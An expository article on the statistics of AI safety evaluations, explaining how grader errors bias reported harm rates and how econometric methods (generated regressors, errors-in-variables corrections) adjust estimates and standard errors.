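# Bias correction and standard errors for harm rates estimated by model-based graders

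## What a graded harm rate measures

A harm rate is the share of an AI model's outputs that count as harmful under a stated standard. Developers publish harm rates, or the corresponding rates of safe answers, when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models and test safeguards. An evaluation can include many thousands of outputs, more than most teams can read carefully, so a second model, the grader, often labels each output as harmful or harmless. The published figure is then the share that the grader labelled harmful.

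Graders make mistakes, so the share of outputs they label harmful can differ from the share that really are harmful. Economists often face a similar problem when they use a variable that was measured badly, such as income recalled in a survey, or one that comes from an earlier calculation and carries its uncertainty. Econometrics, the statistics of economic data, has formulas for both situations. How much of the error in a graded harm rate can those formulas correct, and what has to be true of the grader for them to work?

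### From prompts to a flag rate

An evaluator assembles a set of prompts, the model under test answers them, and the grader labels each answer. The flag rate is the share of answers that the grader marks as harmful. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes a simple example in which Grok 4.20 receives several thousand requests, in six languages, that violate the company's safety policy, and a separate model grades whether Grok 4.20 assisted or refused.

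Changing the grader changes the measurement, even if the test keeps the same name. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page compares two versions of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to the requests and grades the replies with a classifier built on Llama-2-13B. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard gives each request to the model directly and uses its own classifier, so HarmBench scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable.

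The harm rate, θ (theta), is the share of outputs in a stated population whose reference label is harmful. A reference label is the label that evaluators treat as correct, usually after careful human review. Evaluators need to state the population because they rarely draw prompts from ordinary use. For one set of tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI built prompts around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. It also cautions against comparing scores across system cards because policies, graders and datasets change between them.

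A harm rate also depends on the unit of counting, which for θ is the single output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine attack success rates, the harm rates that researchers report for jailbreaks (methods for getting round a model's safeguards). They treat each reported rate as an estimate of a population quantity, and ask researchers to state the success criterion, the distribution of harmful requests and the attack conditions that together define that quantity. One comparison they criticize set a rate of 0.89 for a new method against 0.31 for an older one. The new method drew 392 outputs per prompt and graded the most promising, while the older one drew a single output per prompt. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful output on one try, it has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392. The two rates therefore measure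 different quantities, and would do so even with a perfect grader.

### How grader errors enter the rate

A grader can miss a harmful output or flag a harmless one. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it flags a harmful output, and specificity (Sp) is the probability that it passes a harmless one. Evaluators need both numbers because a grader can do well on one and badly on the other. Sensitivity ranged from 6% to 97% across four graders in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026).

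Flags come from two groups of outputs. Harmful outputs make up a share θ of the population and the grader flags a fraction Se of them, which contributes θ·Se to the flag rate. Harmless outputs make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the grader wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. Adding the contributions gives the flag rate p:

p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this identity for jailbreak judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) use it for graders that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The algebra is the same with "harmful" in place of "correct". Fiedler notes that the observed share of flags, p̂, therefore estimates p, not θ.

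Collecting the terms in θ turns the identity into a straight line:

p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ, where J = Se + Sp − 1

The constant 1 − Sp is the flag rate that a harmless model would get. The slope J, known as Youden's J, is how much the flag rate changes when the harm rate changes by one point. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 when the flags carry no information about harm. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a grader that labels everything positive. Its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so its score is always 100%.

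Subtracting θ from p shows which way the flag rate errs:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) − θ(1 − Se)

The flag rate minus the true harm rate θ equals false alarms minus misses, both as shares of all outputs. The flag rate therefore overstates harm when θ is below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp) and understates it when θ is above that threshold. At the threshold, an imperfect grader gives the right rate because its misses and false alarms cancel.

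False alarms often outnumber misses in safety work because, when harm is rare, there are many harmless outputs to flag by mistake and few harmful ones to miss. But misses can also outnumber false alarms. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.99, the two balance at a harm rate of about 2%. If a model's harm rate is 5%, this grader would flag only 3.45% of its outputs. The flag rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether it overestimates or underestimates the harm rate.

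### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator grades 10,000 outputs from a model whose true harm rate is 5%, using a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so Youden's J is 0.85. The expected grades are as follows.

| Reference label | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| All outputs | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

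The flag rate is 9.25%, nearly double the harm rate, and just over half of the flags are false. Overall agreement with the reference label is a poor guide to a grader's quality when harm is rare. This grader agrees with the label on 94.75% of outputs, but a grader that passed every output would agree on 95% and have a J of zero.

The standard error of an estimate measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another. For a simple proportion p, the usual formula is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of outputs. With 10,000 independent outputs, the standard error is 0.29 percentage points. The ordinary 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 8.7% to 9.8%, well above the true harm rate of 5%.

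Bias is the gap between an estimate's average over repeated samples and the quantity it is meant to estimate. Here it is 4.25 points, or about fifteen standard errors. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. The interval above has roughly its nominal coverage of 95% for p, but almost zero coverage for θ.

More data makes this worse because the interval narrows around the wrong value. With a million graded outputs, it would run from 9.19% to 9.31%. With only 100 outputs and the same flag rate, it would run from 3.6% to 14.9%, which includes the true rate only because the interval is too wide to be of much use.

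The same errors make improvements look smaller than they are. Suppose retraining halves the model's harm rate to 2.5%, while the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The flag rate falls from 9.25% to about 7.1%, a drop of less than a quarter. If the model produced no harmful outputs at all, the grader would still flag 5% of its outputs.

### Reference labels and the meaning of "harmful"

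Sensitivity and specificity require a right answer for every output, which in turn requires a written definition of "harmful". Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers seldom write one, and that without it, it makes little sense to speak of a judge's accuracy. They reviewed ten requests that one jailbreak study had classed as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and answering the other two would have been fine. The definition also has to be relevant to safety as well as precise. They give "contains the word hibiscus" as an example of a precise definition that has nothing to do with safety.

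A published figure can depend heavily on how "harmful" is defined, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows. Fable 5.1, tested without a system prompt on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, had a harmless response rate of 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points. Anthropic describes the grading as deliberately conservative. In one scenario, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but gave details of how to make an injection safer. The evaluation flagged such replies for their procedural detail, even though many of them actively discouraged drug use. Those flags are correct if "harmful" covers any operational detail, but if it means making the harm more likely, at least some are false alarms and the true harmless response rate is higher than 94.67%. Testing more prompts wouldn't show which definition is right.

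Reviewers disagree about which responses are harmful even when they have a definition. In *DisaBench*, a benchmark of harms to disabled people, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) had two annotators label each of 525 model responses as harmful or safe. Although the annotators had expertise in the field and lived experience of disability, they disagreed on 143 responses, or 27.2%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.31. Among the responses on which both annotators agreed, 17.5% were harmful. After a fifth rater settled the disputes, the rate for the whole set was 23.6%. It could have ranged from about 13%, if that rater had called every disputed response safe, to 40%, if the rater had called them all harmful. The three models ranked in the same order on the agreed labels as on the settled ones, so in this dataset the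 ranking was more stable than the rates.

Some of this disagreement is carelessness or noise, which better review can reduce, but some has other causes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach a reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and the researchers attribute the split to the psychiatrists' differing frameworks and norms. Disagreement persists when models do the labelling. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of model annotators gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of samples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

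Small errors in the reference labels can greatly distort estimates of a grader's quality. If reviewers of the same 10,000 outputs catch all 500 harmful ones but wrongly call 2% of the harmless ones harmful, independently of the grader's mistakes, they label 690 outputs as harmful. The grader flags about 460 of these, so its measured sensitivity is 67%, although it catches 90% of the outputs that meet the written definition. The reviewers' harm rate is 6.9%, and a correction that uses the measured sensitivity and specificity would also return 6.9%.

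Lee and colleagues assume that human reviewers either agree or resolve their disagreements by a protocol fixed in advance, and they treat the outcome as the truth. This is a reasonable starting point for the statistics. It means that θ is the rate at which reviewers following a particular process and definition would call outputs harmful, so estimates from the formulas can get no closer to the truth than that process does.

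### Three sources of error

Once the reference label is settled, a reported rate can still differ from θ for three reasons. The first is the sampling of outputs. A different sample of 10,000 outputs would give a slightly different flag rate, and the standard error of 0.29 points describes that variation, which shrinks as the sample grows. The usual formula assumes the outputs are independent, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so it often underestimates the standard error when an evaluator draws several outputs from each prompt.

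Wrong grades cause the 4.25-point bias, which is the same at any sample size. Econometricians call this kind of problem errors in variables. Their remedies require outside information about the measurement errors, which for a binary grader means its sensitivity and specificity.

Those two numbers have to be estimated, which adds uncertainty. The estimates usually come from a validation sample, a set of outputs that have both a grade and a reference label. If the sample contains 200 harmless outputs, the estimate of specificity has a standard error of about 1.5 points, five times the sampling error of the flag rate. Grading another million outputs without reference labels does not reduce this error. An interval that treats the estimate as exact will be too narrow. Econometric methods for generated regressors, which are variables computed from previously estimated parameters and then used as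 if they were data, add the missing part of the standard error but do not remove bias from wrong grades.

The two bodies of work therefore correct different errors, and a corrected harm rate needs both. It also assumes that the error rates from the validation sample hold for the outputs under evaluation, which neither can guarantee. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 5% of one model's harmless outputs but 8% of another's, because the second model writes in a style that the grader tends to misclassify. If both models have a true harm rate of 5%, their flag rates are 9.25% and 12.1%. Correcting both with the grader's sensitivity and specificity on the first model gives the correct 5% for the first model but 8.4% for the second.

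## Generated regressors: uncertainty from a first estimation step

In the 1970s some macroeconomists argued that growth in the money supply affects unemployment only when it is unexpected. Testing this required data on people's expectations, which nobody had recorded, so in 1977 Robert Barro estimated them. He regressed money growth on variables that people could have known in advance, and took the fitted values as the expected part and the residuals as the unexpected part. He then used the results in a second regression to explain unemployment.

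Barro's fitted values and surprises were generated regressors, which are explanatory variables estimated in an earlier regression. Pagan (1984), in *Econometric Issues in the Analysis of Regressions with Generated Regressors*, worked out what happens when the second regression treats such variables as data. The fitted values depend on estimated coefficients, which would differ in another sample. Ordinary regression output ignores that variation, so its standard errors for the second step are usually wrong.

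A grader is also estimated, since its developers fitted its weights to training data. Whether the same correction therefore applies to every graded harm rate depends on how the correction works.

### Pagan's model

Mitsopoulos and Magdalinos (2003), in *A Modified Least Squares Estimator in Estimating Generated Regressor Models*, write the model as two equations:

y = βz* + Xδ + u

z = z* + v, where z* = Zγ

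Here y is the outcome, z* is the unobserved expectation, and X holds the other explanatory variables. The observed variable z is the expectation plus a surprise v, and Z holds the variables that predict z. The first step regresses z on Z, which gives an estimate of γ and fitted values ẑ. The second step regresses y on ẑ and X.

Putting ẑ in the place of z* adds a piece to the error term:

y = βẑ + Xδ + u + β(z* − ẑ)

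The added piece shrinks as the sample grows, so the two-step estimate of β is consistent, meaning it converges on the true value. The piece soon becomes negligible in any one observation and barely affects the residuals. But it comes from errors in the same few coefficients in every observation, so its effect on the estimate of β shrinks no faster than the effect of u.

The size of the problem is easiest to see when every variable in X also appears in Z. The true variance of the estimate is then the ordinary variance multiplied by 1 + κ, where

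κ = (β²σ²v − 2βσuv) / σ²u

In this formula, σ²u and σ²v are the variances of u and v, and σuv is their covariance. If u and v are uncorrelated, κ is positive and the ordinary standard error is too small. For example, when β²σ²v equals σ²u, the true variance is double the ordinary one, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 83% of the time. More data doesn't help, because both parts of the variance fall at the same rate. Murphy and Topel (1985) warn in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models* that second-step tests are biased even in large samples.

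Correlated errors can make κ negative, and the ordinary standard error is then too large. This happens when β lies between 0 and 2σuv/σ²v. Mitsopoulos and Magdalinos chose variances of 150 and 125 and a covariance of 135 for their simulations. With those values, the formula gives an ordinary standard error about six times too large at β = 1.1 and 3.6 times too small at β = 5.

When β = 0, κ is also zero, and the errors in ẑ drop out because their coefficient is zero. The ordinary t test of the hypothesis that the generated regressor has no effect therefore remains valid. But if the test rejects that hypothesis, the ordinary interval around the estimate is wrong, and so in general are the tests on the other coefficients.

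Pagan also showed that instrumental variables give correct standard errors. The researcher enters the observed z in the second step and uses X and Z as instruments, which restricts the regression to the variation in z that they predict. When X is part of Z, this method returns the two-step coefficients, and estimating the two equations jointly would not be more precise. Oxley and McAleer (1993) survey cases like this, in which the two-step method, usually inefficient, is as efficient as joint estimation. According to Mitsopoulos and Magdalinos, however, few papers that use the two-step method calculate the correct standard errors.

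### The Murphy–Topel formula

Pagan's model is linear, but a first step can just as well be a logistic regression or some other nonlinear model. Newey (1984) and Murphy and Topel were among the first to study two-step estimators for parametric models in general, as Mammen, Rothe and Schienle (2011), in *Semiparametric Estimation with Generated Covariates*, point out. Murphy and Topel's formula covers two steps that each maximize a likelihood, which is the probability of the data as a function of the parameters. Let γ now stand for all the first-step parameters and β for all the second-step ones. Hardin (2002), in *The robust variance estimator for two-stage models*, gives the corrected variance of the estimate of β as

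V2 + V2(C V1 C′ − R V1 C′ − C V1 R′)V2

where a prime marks a transposed matrix. C and R are built from scores. An observation's score is the derivative of its log-likelihood with respect to a parameter, and it measures how strongly that observation pulls the estimate up or down.

- V1 is the variance matrix of the first-step estimates.
- V2 is the variance matrix that ordinary software reports for the second step, as if γ were known exactly.
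- C measures how much the second-step scores for β shift when γ changes. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies each observation's second-step score for β by its second-step score for γ and adds up the products.
- R is the covariance between the two steps' scores. The analyst multiplies each observation's second-step score for β by its first-step score for γ and adds up.

The formula follows from treating the two steps as a single system. Each step chooses its estimates so that its scores sum to zero, which gives two stacked estimating equations, Ψ1(γ) = 0 and Ψ2(γ, β) = 0. β does not appear in the first. In a large sample the estimates are close to the true values, so straight lines approximate both equations well:

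Ψ1 − V1⁻¹(γ̂ − γ) ≈ 0

Ψ2 − C(γ̂ − γ) − V2⁻¹(β̂ − β) ≈ 0

Hats mark estimates, and Ψ1 and Ψ2 are now the sums of scores at the true values. The first line gives γ̂ − γ ≈ V1Ψ1. Substituting that into the second gives

β̂ − β ≈ V2(Ψ2 − C V1 Ψ1)

The error in β̂ is therefore the second step's own sampling error minus a term for the error carried over from the first step. If both likelihoods are correct, Ψ1 has variance V1⁻¹, Ψ2 has variance V2⁻¹, and their covariance is R. Taking the variance of the right-hand side then gives the Murphy–Topel formula.

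A more general version needs only the estimating equations, not the likelihoods, so it also covers least squares and simple averages, including an average of grades. It is A⁻¹BA⁻ᵀ, where A contains the derivatives of the stacked equations, B is the covariance matrix of those equations, and −T denotes the inverse of the transpose. Statisticians call it the sandwich estimator because B sits between A⁻¹ and its transpose. Terza (2016), in *Simpler standard errors for two-stage optimization estimators*, credits the general result to Newey and McFadden (1994) and White (1994).

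### How much the correction changes

Hardin works through data on 100 credit card applicants. The first step is a logistic regression that uses each applicant's age, income, home ownership and self-employment to predict whether the card company accepted the application. The second step models the number of derogatory credit reports on each applicant, using age, income, monthly expenditure and the predicted probability of acceptance.

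| Coefficient on | Estimate | Ordinary standard error | Murphy–Topel | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenditure | −0.0069 | 0.0020 | 0.0043 | 0.0030 |
| Age | 0.073 | 0.054 | 0.110 | 0.099 |
| Income | 0.045 | 0.174 | 0.438 | 0.362 |
| Predicted probability | 4.63 | 3.66 | 10.83 | 8.20 |

The standard error of the coefficient on expenditure more than doubles under the Murphy–Topel formula, even though expenditure is not a generated regressor. The coefficient's z statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, goes from −3.41 to −1.62, and its p-value from 0.001 to 0.106. The error in the predicted probability affects every coefficient in the second step, including those on variables that the researcher observed exactly.

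The two corrections also give different results. With the sandwich standard error, the z statistic for expenditure is about −2.3, which is still significant at the 5% level. Both methods are large-sample approximations, and the sample has only 100 applicants.

Hardin compared the Murphy–Topel formula with the sandwich in 10,000 simulations at each of several sample sizes. When both models were correct and the sample had 1,000 observations, nominal 95% intervals from either method covered the true coefficients between 94.7% and 95.7% of the time. When Hardin made the second step's error variance depend on one of its regressors, coverage for that regressor's coefficient dropped to 88.3% with Murphy–Topel but was 95.0% with the sandwich. The Murphy–Topel formula starts from V2, so any error in V2 carries over to its result. Terza prefers Murphy–Topel for two likelihood steps because it is easier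 to calculate and, if the likelihoods are correct, equally robust. The sandwich is safer for graded outputs because several answers to one prompt are rarely independent, and an analyst can account for this by building B from prompts instead of single outputs.

The size of the correction depends heavily on the first step. Hardin's first step predicts acceptance poorly, with a p-value of 0.07 on a joint test of its four predictors. Terza's example, a study of smoking in pregnancy and birthweight with 1,388 observations, has a much stronger first step, and the correction only moves the t statistic on cigarettes from −4.08 to −3.68. *Standard Error Biases When Using Generated Regressors in Accounting Research* (Chen, Hribar and Melessa, 2023) finds the same problem in common accounting measures. The more precise the generated regressor, the smaller the bias in the standard error. As a remedy,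 Chen and colleagues suggest a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters of observations.

### What the formula assumes

The first premise is that the first step is consistent. The derivation measures variation around the true γ, so if the first step converges to another value, the second step is usually inconsistent too. McKenzie and McAleer (1994), in *On the Effects of Misspecification Errors in Models with Generated Regressors*, show that omitting relevant variables from the first step generally makes the two-step estimator inconsistent. Including irrelevant ones typically only reduces precision, provided the errors of the two equations are uncorrelated. A corrected standard error around an inconsistent estimate has the same defect as the narrow interval around 9.25% in the worked example.

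The generated variable must also be a smooth function of a few parameters, because the derivation uses linear approximations. Flexible first steps, which estimate a whole function, must meet further conditions. One condition that Mammen and colleagues discuss is that the error in the estimated functions must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size. The variance can then gain two extra terms, which cancel in some cases.

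Finally, the analyst needs V1, the variance matrix of the first-step parameters. The ordinary output of the first step includes it, since the second step has no effect on the first. But an evaluator who takes a calibrated score from another organization may receive the fitted parameters without V1, and then cannot use the formula.

### What R measures

The matrix R measures whether chance errors in the two steps tend to occur together. It does not protect against a grader whose mistakes depend on what it is grading. With one parameter in each step, the correction adds V2²V1·C(C − 2R) to the variance. This term is negative when C is positive and R is more than half of C, as happens in Pagan's model when β lies between 0 and 2σuv/σ²v.

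Terza proves that R is zero in expectation when the second step is correctly specified. The proof requires the second-step error to average zero given all the data used in the first step. Pagan's correlated errors violate this condition. R is also zero whenever the two steps use independent samples.

In the earlier example of two models with different false alarm rates, the evaluator measures the grader's errors on one model's outputs and uses them to correct the harm rate estimated from a fresh sample of the other's. The samples are independent, so R is zero, but the second model's corrected harm rate centres on 8.4% instead of 5%. The formula describes how far the estimate varies around 8.4%.

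### A grader with frozen weights

Most evaluators use a grader whose developers have already estimated its weights, and those weights stay fixed throughout the evaluation. If an evaluator drew another 10,000 outputs, the grader would label them with the same weights. V1 measures how much the weights vary between repeated samples, so here it is zero. Every term in the Murphy–Topel correction contains V1, so the correction is also zero, leaving only V2, the ordinary variance.

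In the worked example, the standard error of the flag rate therefore stays at 0.29 points and the bias stays at 4.25 points. The standard error would have to be about 2.2 points for the 95% interval to include the true rate of 5%, and no term in the formula raises it that far. The bias comes from wrong scores, and correcting it requires the errors-in-variables methods.

This also holds for a grader that sometimes gives different labels to the same output. If it grades each output once and independently, the variation in its labels is already part of the variation in the flags, so the ordinary formula accounts for it.

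A different training run would have produced a different grader, so the weights are uncertain in that sense. An evaluator could retrain the grader many times and measure how much the flag rate varies, but this would only show how much published rates depend on which grader the developers happened to train. If every retrained grader had a sensitivity near 0.90 and a specificity near 0.95, their flag rates would cluster around 9.25%, and an interval built from the spread would centre there too.

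Training a grader also doesn't meet the formula's premises. Consistency would require the grader to approach the reference labels as its training data grew, but a grader trained on a different definition of harm would approach that definition instead. A large neural network also has far too many parameters for the formula, and many different settings fit about equally well, so there is no single γ for V1 to describe.

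### Where a real first step exists

An evaluator's analysis has a first estimation step when the reported rate is calculated from something the evaluator had to estimate first. The most common case is a correction that uses estimated sensitivity and specificity, and the stacked equations apply to it directly.

Tuning a threshold can also be a first estimation step. Many graders produce a score, and the evaluator chooses the cut-off above which an output counts as flagged. Suppose the evaluator sets it so that 5% of 200 harmless validation outputs exceed it. The false alarm rate in the population will differ from 5% by chance, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, the same as for a specificity estimated from 200 outputs. The flag rate will vary by almost as much. The standard error should include this variation if the evaluator reports the flag rate at the cut-off that would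 give exactly 5% false alarms in the population, because the chosen cut-off is only an estimate of that one. If the evaluator reports the flag rate at the chosen cut-off, the cut-off is fixed, like the grader's weights, and the variation can be left out.

Fitting a calibration curve is the closest match to Barro's procedure. The evaluator uses outputs with reference labels to estimate the probability of harm at each score, then averages those probabilities over all graded outputs. The simplest curve has two points, one for flagged outputs and one for passed ones. In the worked example, 48.6% of flagged outputs and 0.55% of passed outputs are harmful. Weighting these by the shares of outputs flagged and passed, 9.25% and 90.75%, gives the true rate of 5%.

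Suppose the evaluator estimates the two probabilities from separate random samples of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 passed outputs from the same population. Treating them as known gives a standard error of 0.14 points for the harm rate. The stacked equations add the variance of each estimated probability, multiplied by the square of its weight, which raises the standard error to 0.29 points. An interval that left out the first step would cover the true harm rate only about 65% of the time. Grading a million outputs would reduce the 0.14 to 0.014, but the first step would still contribute about 0.26 points until reviewers labelled more outputs.

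## Errors in variables: when the score itself is wrong

The right correction for a grader's errors depends on how the errors relate to the true values and on whether the score is the outcome or an explanatory variable. The same errors can distort the results far more when the score is an explanatory variable.

### Classical error

Suppose a grader scores the severity of each output on a continuous scale, and an analyst wants to know how severity affects complaints from users. Let x be an output's true severity, y the number of complaints and x̂ the grader's score:

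y = α + βx + u

x̂ = x + e

The error e is classical if it averages zero and is uncorrelated with both x and u, the other influences on complaints.

In a large sample, the slope from regressing y on x̂ is the covariance of x̂ and y divided by the variance of x̂. Classical error adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at β·Var(x), but it raises the variance to Var(x) + Var(e). The slope therefore converges on

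β · Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(e))

The fraction is less than 1, so the estimated effect is too close to zero, which econometricians call attenuation. If the errors have a quarter of the variance of true severity, the slope is 80% of β, however large the sample. Many of the highest scores belong to outputs that the grader overrated, so complaints rise less steeply with the score than with severity. The errors can also bias the coefficients on control variables. If longer outputs tend to be more severe, the coefficient on length picks up part of the effect of severity that the noisy score misses.

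### Berkson error and errors in the outcome

With Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, the true value varies around the recorded one: x = x̂ + e, where e is uncorrelated with x̂. A laboratory may give every animal the same dose, for example, while the amount absorbed differs from animal to animal. Substituting for x gives

y = α + βx̂ + (βe + u)

If u is uncorrelated with x̂, so is the term in brackets, so the slope converges to β and the error only adds noise. A calibrated score has this kind of error. Among outputs with a score of 0.3, 30% are harmful, and the share matches the score at every other value too, so the true labels vary around the scores.

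Classical error in the outcome is also fairly harmless in a linear model. It becomes part of the error term u, and if it is uncorrelated with the explanatory variables, the estimated slope is still correct on average. An error with the same variance as u raises the standard error by 41%. An analyst testing whether longer prompts lead to more severe outputs can therefore use a noisy severity score and lose only precision.

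Calibrated scores are riskier as outcomes, because their average shifts towards the overall harm rate of the outputs used for calibration. In the worked example, the calibrated probability of harm is 48.6% for a flagged output and 0.55% for a passed one. If a second model has a harm rate of 15%, and the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on its outputs, those probabilities average 9.1%. A true gap of 10 points between the models would appear as 4.1 points.

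### Why a yes/no label cannot have classical error

Most harm graders give a yes/no label. Write harmful as 1 and harmless as 0. A grader can only misread a true 1 downward, which is an error of −1, and a true 0 upward, which is an error of +1. The average error is therefore −(1 − Se) among harmful outputs and 1 − Sp among harmless ones, or −0.10 and +0.05 in the worked example. The covariance between the error and the true label is

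−θ(1 − θ)(1 − J)

The covariance between a grader's error and the true label is negative for every grader that makes mistakes, so the error cannot be classical. Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, trace the point to a 1973 paper by Aigner and warn that methods built for classical error do not easily carry over to misclassified labels.

An error in a yes/no outcome therefore costs more than precision. Suppose a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on models A and B. The flag rate of each is 1 − Sp plus J times its harm rate, and subtracting one from the other gives

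pA − pB = J(θA − θB)

The false alarms on harmless outputs cancel, but the true gap is still multiplied by J. If the true harm rates are 15% and 5%, the flag rates are 17.75% and 9.25%, and the 10-point gap appears as 8.5 points. With 10,000 independent outputs from each model, the usual 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7.6 to 9.4 points. Such intervals would contain the true gap in only about 12% of repeated samples. J also multiplies every slope in a linear regression of the flags on output characteristics, provided the grader's error rates do not vary with those characteristics.

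If the two models have equal harm rates, their expected flag rates are also equal, and the ordinary test for a difference remains valid. Ratios are distorted more than differences because false alarms do not cancel in a ratio. Model A's harm rate is three times model B's, but the grader flags model A only 1.9 times as often.

Using the flag as an explanatory variable shrinks the estimate much further. Suppose harmful outputs are 200 words longer than harmless ones on average, and the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with length. A regression of length on the flag compares flagged outputs, of which 48.6% are harmful, with passed outputs, of which 0.55% are. The difference in average length is only 96 words. In general, the true coefficient is multiplied by

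1 − a − b

where a is the share of flags that are false and b is the share of passes that are misses. Here a is 0.514 and b is 0.006, so the factor is 0.48, compared with 0.85 when the flag is the outcome.

### Misclassified outcomes in probit and logit models

Analysts often model a yes/no outcome with a probit or logit, which uses an S-shaped curve to keep predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. In 1998 Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton adapted these models to misclassified outcomes. If an output with characteristics w is harmful with probability F(w′β), the grader flags it with probability

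(1 − Sp) + J·F(w′β)

As the probability of harm rises from 0 to 1, the probability of a flag rises from 1 − Sp to Se, so a characteristic's effect on the probability of a flag is J times its effect on the probability of harm.

An ordinary logit fits a curve that runs from 0 to 1, and its coefficients do not shrink by the same factor. In the comparison of models A and B, the true difference in log odds is 1.21, but the estimate from the flags is 0.75, which is 62% of the true value instead of 85%.

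Hausman and coauthors estimated the two error rates together with β by maximum likelihood, without a validation sample. An earlier working paper, Hausman and Scott Morton (1994), *Misclassification of a dependent variable in a discrete response setting*, applied this approach to job changes in a US household survey. It found substantial misclassification, much more of it among people recorded as having changed jobs than among those recorded as having stayed.

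The method infers the error rates from the floor and the ceiling, so it is poorly suited to most safety evaluations. If few outputs have a predicted probability of harm near 1, the data contain little information about the ceiling, and therefore about sensitivity. The estimate then depends mainly on the assumed shape of F. An overall flag rate with no explanatory variables is a single number, so it cannot determine θ, Se and Sp at once.

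The method also requires error rates that are unrelated to the covariates. Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, derived the bias when this fails and checked the consequences on US survey reports of food stamp receipt. Linked administrative records showed who had really received the benefit. Estimators that assumed unrelated errors made the bias worse in every case they examined where this was false. Estimators that let the errors depend on the covariates did well, but they needed either validation data or an accurate model of misreporting.

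In the earlier example of two equally harmful models with different false alarm rates, dividing by J widens the spurious gap from 2.9 points to 3.4. The 2013 version of *Misclassification In Binary Choice Models* proposes tests for whether misclassification is present and what form it takes, to help analysts choose an estimator.

### The right width and the wrong centre

Economists now label millions of documents with language models and use the labels as explanatory variables. The error rates are often around 1%. In *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) asked when errors this small can be ignored.

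Battaglia and colleagues assume that the measurement error shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate that keeps the bias and the standard error comparable in size. This assumption is a mathematical device for approximating a finite sample in which both matter. The usual large-sample theory is little help here because if the error rate stays fixed, the bias eventually becomes much larger than the sampling error, and if the error rate falls quickly enough, the bias disappears.

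Their first example is an index of economic policy uncertainty. Let x be the true rate of uncertainty in a month, and x̂ the share of that month's C newspaper articles that mention it. The sampling variance of x̂ is x(1 − x)/C, so months with more articles have less measurement error. The framework sets

√n · E[1/C] → κ

where n is the number of months, E denotes an average over the population, and κ measures the size of the measurement error relative to sampling error. (It is unrelated to the κ in Pagan's variance formula.) Proposition 1 gives the distribution of the estimated slope in a large sample:

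√n(β̂ − β) → N( −κβ · E[x(1 − x)]/Var(x), E[u²(x − E[x])²]/Var(x)² )

The first entry is the mean and the second is the variance. The mean comes from the attenuation formula. Because Var(e) equals E[1/C]·E[x(1 − x)], the slope falls short of β by roughly β·E[1/C]·E[x(1 − x)]/Var(x). Multiplying this gap by √n turns E[1/C] into κ.

The variance does not depend on κ. It is the same as it would be with the true values of x, and the ordinary standard error estimates it correctly. The usual interval therefore has the right width but is centred on the wrong value. A nominal 95% interval covers the true slope 83% of the time if the bias is one standard error, and 48% of the time if it is two.

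For yes/no labels, κ is √n times the share of all observations that are false positives, so quadrupling the data doubles κ for the same classifier. In one simulation, Battaglia and colleagues used 25,000 observations with a label that was wrong 1.2% of the time. The bias was small in absolute terms, but the usual 95% interval covered the true coefficient only about 5% of the time.

With a generated regressor like Barro's, the confidence interval is centred correctly but has the wrong width, because the error in the shared coefficients changes direction from sample to sample. A classifier makes a separate mistake on each document. In a large sample, the average of these mistakes is close to a constant, so they shift the estimate by nearly the same amount every time.

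An ordinary bootstrap does not remove the shift either, because the resampled labels contain the same mistakes. Christensen and colleagues simulated 8,000 observations, about 0.6% of which were false positives. The ordinary bootstrap interval covered the true coefficient 15.5% of the time, no better than the usual formula. They propose drawing a simulated true label and a simulated machine label for each observation, so that the two disagree as often as they did in an audit. This recentred the interval and raised coverage to 85%. Two further adjustments, one for uncertainty in the audited error rates, brought it to 94.5%.

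### Two remedies

Battaglia and colleagues first propose estimating the bias and removing it. For labels, this requires auditing m observations, which can be far fewer than n. Gao's (2026) lecture notes, *AI/ML Generated Regressors*, summarize a later version of the paper. According to the notes, reviewers only need to check the sampled observations that the classifier marked positive, since no others can be false positives.

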